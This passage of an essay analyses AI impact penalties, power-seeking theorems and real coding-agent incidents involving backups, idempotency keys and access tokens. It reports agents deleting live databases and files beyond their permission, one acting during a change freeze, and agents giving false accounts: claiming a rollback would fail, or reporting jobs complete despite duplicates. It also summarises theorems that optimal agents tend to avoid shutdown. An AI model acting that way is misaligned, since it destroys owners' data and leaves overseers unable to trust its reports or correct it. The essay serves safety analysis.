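where $V_R(s)$ is the attainable utility for reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

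"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, keeping more options open tends to be optimal. "Tends" here refers to all the versions of a reward function that result from swapping its rewards between states. For any reward function, at least as many of these versions favour the branch with more options as favour the other branch. Optimal agents therefore tend to avoid being switched off, since an agent that is off has only one future.

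These results apply more to an equipped agent protecting what it has than to a bare agent acquiring things. The theorem about options covers forks where each branch leads to states that the agent can't reach any other way. Choosing whether to scrap its only machine for good is such a fork, but choosing whether to wait a day before building one isn't. These examples are inferred from the theorem's conditions. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

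They also show that seeking power isn't always optimal. In one small example, an agent chooses between a position that gives access to three final states and one that gives access to only two of them. The first position has more power (0.75 compared with 0.67), but with random rewards, moving there is optimal only a third of the time. The bracket filed by hand is similar, because building a machine that makes everything can waste time if you want one thing and have a quicker way to get it.

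In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that neither set of results supports the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. Agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help with many goals, let alone pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank. Thorstad also finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for a region will strip it, and compares this to grinding coffee beans every morning.

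Thorstad adds that the designers choose how much each region matters, so they could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. A high weight helps only if the agent also has the right idea of what is good for the region. In the Bit Universe, the agent turns nearly every bit in a region it values into a one or burns it, whatever the people living there would prefer.

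Some of Thorstad's other remedies seem more promising, such as capping the agent's utility or having it ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic. Like the single bracket, a cap sets a point after which the agent gains nothing from having more. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that even an agent that stops at "good enough" might reach that point by building a powerful helper.

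The later paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also by Thorstad, objects to counting reward functions. An agent acts on the values it has, so it matters little what it would do if those values were swapped around. The paper also considers replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. If that seems absurd because the states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

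The same trick works in a workshop. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between a room with the machine and a room full of loose steel bars. If it can rearrange the bars in a single step, and the model treats every arrangement as a separate state, the theorem could favour the room with the bars. As with the old and new vase, the answer depends on how finely someone divides the world into states.

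Thorstad's criticism of the leap from these theorems to catastrophe seems right, but it is much weaker against the narrow claim about bare starts. If a task requires a machine, an agent that lacks one has a reason to get it, whatever other reward functions would favour. A bare start alone doesn't give the agent a reason to get more than the task requires. For that, it would also need a goal with no natural end, or a belief that more equipment would make success more certain.

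### The two starts side by side

The table collects the earlier figures for the machine and the bracket when steel is plentiful. The last column is for the shop agent burning down the shop. A measure of danger should score that well above either way of making a bracket. Flooding the town would score zero in every row unless the measure covered the town or its people.

| Measure | Bare start: builds the machine, then makes the bracket | Well-equipped start: makes the bracket | Well-equipped start: burns down the shop |
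|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, losses only (relative reachability ignores gains in the same way) | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a discount factor of 0.996 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| The same at 0.9, divided by what the agent could attain anyway, stepwise baseline | 2.2 in total | 0 | 0.88 |
| The same at 0.9, divided, initial inaction baseline | 7.2 at every step while the machine stands | 0 | 0.88 at every step until the agent starts to rebuild |
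| Ten listed facts, one of them about the machine | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The owner's abilities, losses only | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

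## Backups, undo and access rights in software agents

A software agent can delete a company's customer table with one command. If the company has a tested backup, somebody restores the table and few people hear about it, but without one, the company may not survive the same command.

Relative reachability captures this difference, as it did for the vase with and without a shop. If a restore takes the agent ten steps and the reachability discount is 0.99, deleting the table incurs a penalty of 0.05 with the backup and 0.5 without it. If the restore works only half the time, as an untested one might, the penalty is 0.27. (These penalties and those below are derivations from the published formulas.)

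The calculation assumes that the agent knows whether a backup exists and whether it works. In recent accidents, agents have overestimated their safeguards in some cases and underestimated them in others.

### Which safeguards reverse an effect

A *backup* is a separate copy of the data, and a *snapshot* is a copy of a whole disk or database at one moment. Either makes a deletion reversible, but restores the data only as it was when the copy was made. According to *Backups*, a help page from the cloud hosting company Railway, customers can schedule daily backups that last six days, weekly ones that last 27 days and monthly ones that last 89. A customer who loses a table just before the daily copy can lose nearly a day's entries. One who notices the damage ten days later has to use a weekly copy, which may be a week older than the damage. Whether last week's table counts as the same table depends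 on how finely somebody divides the states, as with the old and new vase.

A snapshot may also cover only some kinds of deletion. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted a group of tables in a database and asked Railway to recover them, as it had recovered another customer's data. The reply was that the other customer had lost a whole *volume* (a virtual disk), and that Railway's safeguard was for that kind of event.

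A *rollback* returns an entire application to an earlier checkpoint. It reverses the deletion but discards everything since the checkpoint, including good work, so it also has an impact. Railway's point-in-time recovery avoids some of this. Railway says the customer picks a moment and gets a new service containing the data from that moment.

Some systems delay permanent deletion. They hide the data at once but keep it for a fixed period, such as 48 hours, during which anyone with the right access can restore it. After that, the deletion is irreversible. If each step is an hour, a penalty that compares acting with not acting only at step nine misses the permanent loss at hour 48. A penalty that averages over the whole rollout, with a discount of 0.99 per step, counts that loss at 62% of the weight of an immediate one.

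A *staging copy* is a duplicate of the live system for trying out changes. It limits the damage from a mistake to the duplicate, though it doesn't make anything reversible, and it works only if the agent is actually in the duplicate. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, describes a September 2026 case in which the user had told Claude Code to change only a test copy. A Windows feature that makes one folder point to another led it out of the copy, and it deleted roughly 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds.

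### Two deletions and what the agents assumed

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but the rollback worked. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

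Replit's own documentation could have settled whether a rollback would restore the database. According to a guide quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers database changes as well as code edits. The data was safe, but if Lemkin had believed the agent's mistaken claim and spent a week re-entering records, a later rollback would have erased that work.

The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume that held the live database, and the same call deleted the backups stored with it. When asked why, the agent said it had guessed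 that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked.

The people involved then misjudged whether the data could be recovered. PocketOS had a full backup, but it was three months old, so the founder, Jer Crane, at first had no way to get the recent data back and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway also kept offsite copies in case of disaster, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway eventually recovered all the data, but the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

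The effect of those 30 hours on the penalty depends on the length of a step. If a step is an hour, the restore takes 30 steps and the penalty is 0.13 for anyone who can order it. If a step is a minute, the restore takes 1,800 steps and the penalty is 0.5, the same as for permanent loss. Software agents often act every few seconds, so if a designer counts each tool call as one step, being able to recover slowly will reduce the penalty by almost nothing.

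Neither agent had an impact penalty. The table shows the penalty that relative reachability would give in similar cases if the agent calculated it from its own assumptions.

| What is true | What the agent assumes | Penalty it calculates | Penalty on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table is live and a rollback works | No rollback is possible | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The table is live and has no backup | The table is a disposable copy | 0 | 0.5 |
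| The table is live and its backup works half the time | The backup always works | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The first row resembles the Replit case and the second resembles the PocketOS case. An agent that underrates its safeguards will be too careful before a deletion, which is usually the better mistake, but afterwards it may talk its owner out of attempting a recovery. If it overrates them, it gets a low penalty when it is about to do the most damage. Giving the penalty more weight doesn't help, because a penalty of zero stays zero at any weight.

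The agents' explanations are weak evidence of what caused their errors. A language model can produce a plausible account of its error without access to the cause, and Lemkin suspected that Replit's agent might have made up its answer about rollback.

### Repeating a request safely

Backups repair a loss, while other tools prevent an agent from doing something twice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a program that asks a code host to merge a change, gets confirmation, and crashes before recording it. When the program restarts, its records show an unfinished job, so it sends the request again.

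The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same whenever the program repeats a request. The receiving service looks up the key and, if it has already carried out the request, returns the earlier result instead of acting again. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the service stores each key for 24 hours by default, so a repeat after that would count as a new request.

An idempotency key reduces the total effect of a retried payment, since there is one charge on the customer's card instead of two. It doesn't make that charge reversible or show the agent whether it went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested a system with its protection against duplicates left on and the check that follows a crash switched off. The system still avoided repeats but could no longer resolve uncertain outcomes.

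Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents cope without idempotency keys. The study ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated jobs, such as billing customers and announcing software releases, injected faults into the services, and used a hidden ledger to record what actually happened. When a service had completed an action but its reply was lost, six leading models repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases, because they checked whether it had already happened before trying again.

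Checking fails when the request is still on its way. Suppose an agent posts an announcement, gets no reply, and finds no announcement on the site. The request may have been lost, or it may arrive in two minutes. The agent can't tell which, so to guarantee that the announcement appears, it must post again, which creates a duplicate if the first request was only delayed. Li proves that no amount of checking can avoid this unless the agent knows how long a request can take to arrive. In the experiments, the six models caused a duplicate in 56% of these cases.

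Li's figure of 74% is for a different fault, in which the network delivers one request twice. The agent sees an ordinary success and may do nothing wrong. Some later accounts combine the two figures. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, write that leading agents repeat a write in 56–74% of episodes and that keys cut this rate from 28% to 4%. But 56% and 74% are results for two different faults, not the ends of a range, and the drop from 28% to 4% is an average over a wider mix of faults. For late requests alone, keys cut duplicates from 61% to 9% in a test of four models. For double deliveries, keys cut duplicates from 74% to 7%.

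In Li's most interesting result for impact penalties, the leading models caused fewer duplicates on services that gave them no way to check an action's result (13%) than on services where they could look up the result of a similar action (about 30%). They usually asked a human operator if they had no way to check, but relied on a lookup where one existed, even when it couldn't show a request that was still on its way.

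A safety layer had a similar effect on one model, GPT-6 Sol. The layer announced that it would verify the outcome before any repeat, but it couldn't detect requests in transit either. When requests were late, the model asked the operator in 3% of cases with the layer, down from 12% without it, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. I think this is the best evidence that a safeguard can do harm when an agent expects too much of it. The agents also rarely noticed the duplicates. They reported the job as complete in 90% of the episodes that had one.

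### Training a model to recognise what its tools do

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to teach small models the consequences of their tools directly. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has a label. A *pure* tool only computes something, a *read* tool looks at data, a *write* tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a *destructive* tool does something irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. A second label records whether repeating the call changes anything. In the system prompt, they told the model to ask before irreversible actions and never to repeat an action that creates, sends or pays.

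These labels are separate because a call can be safe to repeat but still do serious harm the first time. Cancelling an order twice leaves the same result as cancelling it once, but that result may be disastrous.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small add-on for their main model, Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters. They used about 21,000 examples of correct tool use, roughly 6,000 of them from EffectWorld. They tested the trained model on new tasks of the same kinds, on harder office tasks with unfamiliar requests and distracting tools, and on an online shop whose tools never appeared in training. An automatic checker replayed every call, so no other model had to judge the results.

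| Test | Tasks | Success before training | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar office tasks | 498 | 53% | 99% |
| Harder office tasks | 775 | 52% | 82% |
| Online shop | 547 | 74% | 83% |

On the familiar tasks, the untrained model took 94 destructive actions without asking, and one trained version took none. But in the shop, the untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times, while the trained model in the table did so 24 times. That model and an earlier trained version each paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to associate asking with particular tool names. The models don't see the labels by default, so they had little other information for deciding when to ask.

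Putting the labels into the tool descriptions and varying the tool names reduced unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19. Another version, which learned to recognise when the available tools didn't fit a request, took 64 unconfirmed actions. The most careful version took 5 but completed only 67% of the shop tasks.

Training also did not fix the kind of guess that caused trouble at PocketOS. Some of the harder tasks used a first name that two contacts shared, so the model had to ask which one the user meant. Every version scored zero on those tasks, before and after training.

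Fixed labels can't account for differences in infrastructure, even if they are otherwise accurate. EffectWorld marks "delete event" as destructive for every office, even one that keeps backups. By the paper's definitions, a deletion that somebody can correct tomorrow should count as a write, and the same call should become destructive once the last backup expires. Treating every deletion as permanent is at least safe, because unnecessary confirmation requests are a smaller problem than relying on an untested backup.

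### Access that repairs and access that destroys

An agent with permission to delete a database table could do so by accident, but the deletion is less serious if the agent can also restore the table. Broad access usually includes both permissions, so an agent with more power has less reason to be careful.

This is tolerable while the backup survives, but an agent with broad access can often delete the backup too. Suppose the state also records whether a backup exists, so that there are four states, and ignore the discount. Deleting either the table or the backup while the other exists incurs no penalty, because the agent could recreate it from the other. Deleting both at once incurs a penalty of 0.75, because it makes three of the four states unreachable. An agent that deletes old backups to save space would therefore incur no penalty, even though a later accidental deletion of the table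 could not be undone.

The obvious protection is to keep a copy where the agent can't reach it. In November 2026, according to Cross, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes during a job that involved renumbering pages. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach. The deletion would count as a permanent loss under an impact measure based on what the agent can do, but only as a nuisance under one based on what Baude can do.

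An owner can give the agent the right to restore from a backup without the right to change or delete it. The low penalty for deleting the table is then justified, because the agent can't remove the backup that keeps the penalty low.

The PocketOS agent had far more access than anybody intended. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* says that the agent found a *token*, a long password that programs use, in an unrelated file. Crane said that PocketOS had created the token for routine work and didn't realise it could reach the live system. Attainable utility would hardly have changed when the agent picked up the token, because the best available plan already included opening that file.

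### What developers require, and whether anyone computes a penalty

After the deletion, Abdelwahab set out two rules for Railway. Destructive actions should be reversible, and a token should allow no more than its task needs. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but programs could bypass the delay by sending commands directly. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands and to the backups. It already offered tokens for a single project, a single workspace or a whole account. PocketOS had an account-wide token, and Abdelwahab concedes that the choice between token types wasn't clear enough.

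Replit responded similarly. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, Fortune reports. Separating the databases limits what the agent can damage, and better rollback shortens the time the damage lasts. Railway leaves more of the separation to the customer, who has to choose the right token and set up separate environments.

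The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets whoever supplies a tool mark it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, but treats these marks as hints. Unlike Railway's delay, which works even if the agent is confused, a hint helps only if some program or model acts on it. Li recommends that tools accept idempotency keys for every action that isn't already safe to repeat, offer a way to check each action's status, and state how long a request can remain in transit.

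Kovalenko and Redchych teach the rule of asking a person first. The rule is sensible, but the person needs enough information to answer well. If the PocketOS agent had asked for permission to delete a staging volume, Crane might well have agreed. A useful request would have to identify the data on the volume and include the date it was last restored successfully.

None of these safeguards computes a formal impact penalty. They apply the same delay or label to a trivial file and to a company's only database. Kovalenko and Redchych's review of earlier work discusses side-effect penalties under reinforcement learning. For language-model agents, it lists simulated tests, permission rules, and a system called POLAR that blocks calls whose actions are hard to reverse. This is indirect evidence that no deployed agent uses such a penalty, though a company could be running one without publishing it.

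Building one would require an accurate, current record of the backups and who can use them. That information is often spread across several companies. Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in an AI supply chain can generally see only the parts it manages. At PocketOS, the agent hadn't identified the disk it was deleting, the owner didn't know what the token could do, and only Railway knew about the offsite copies.
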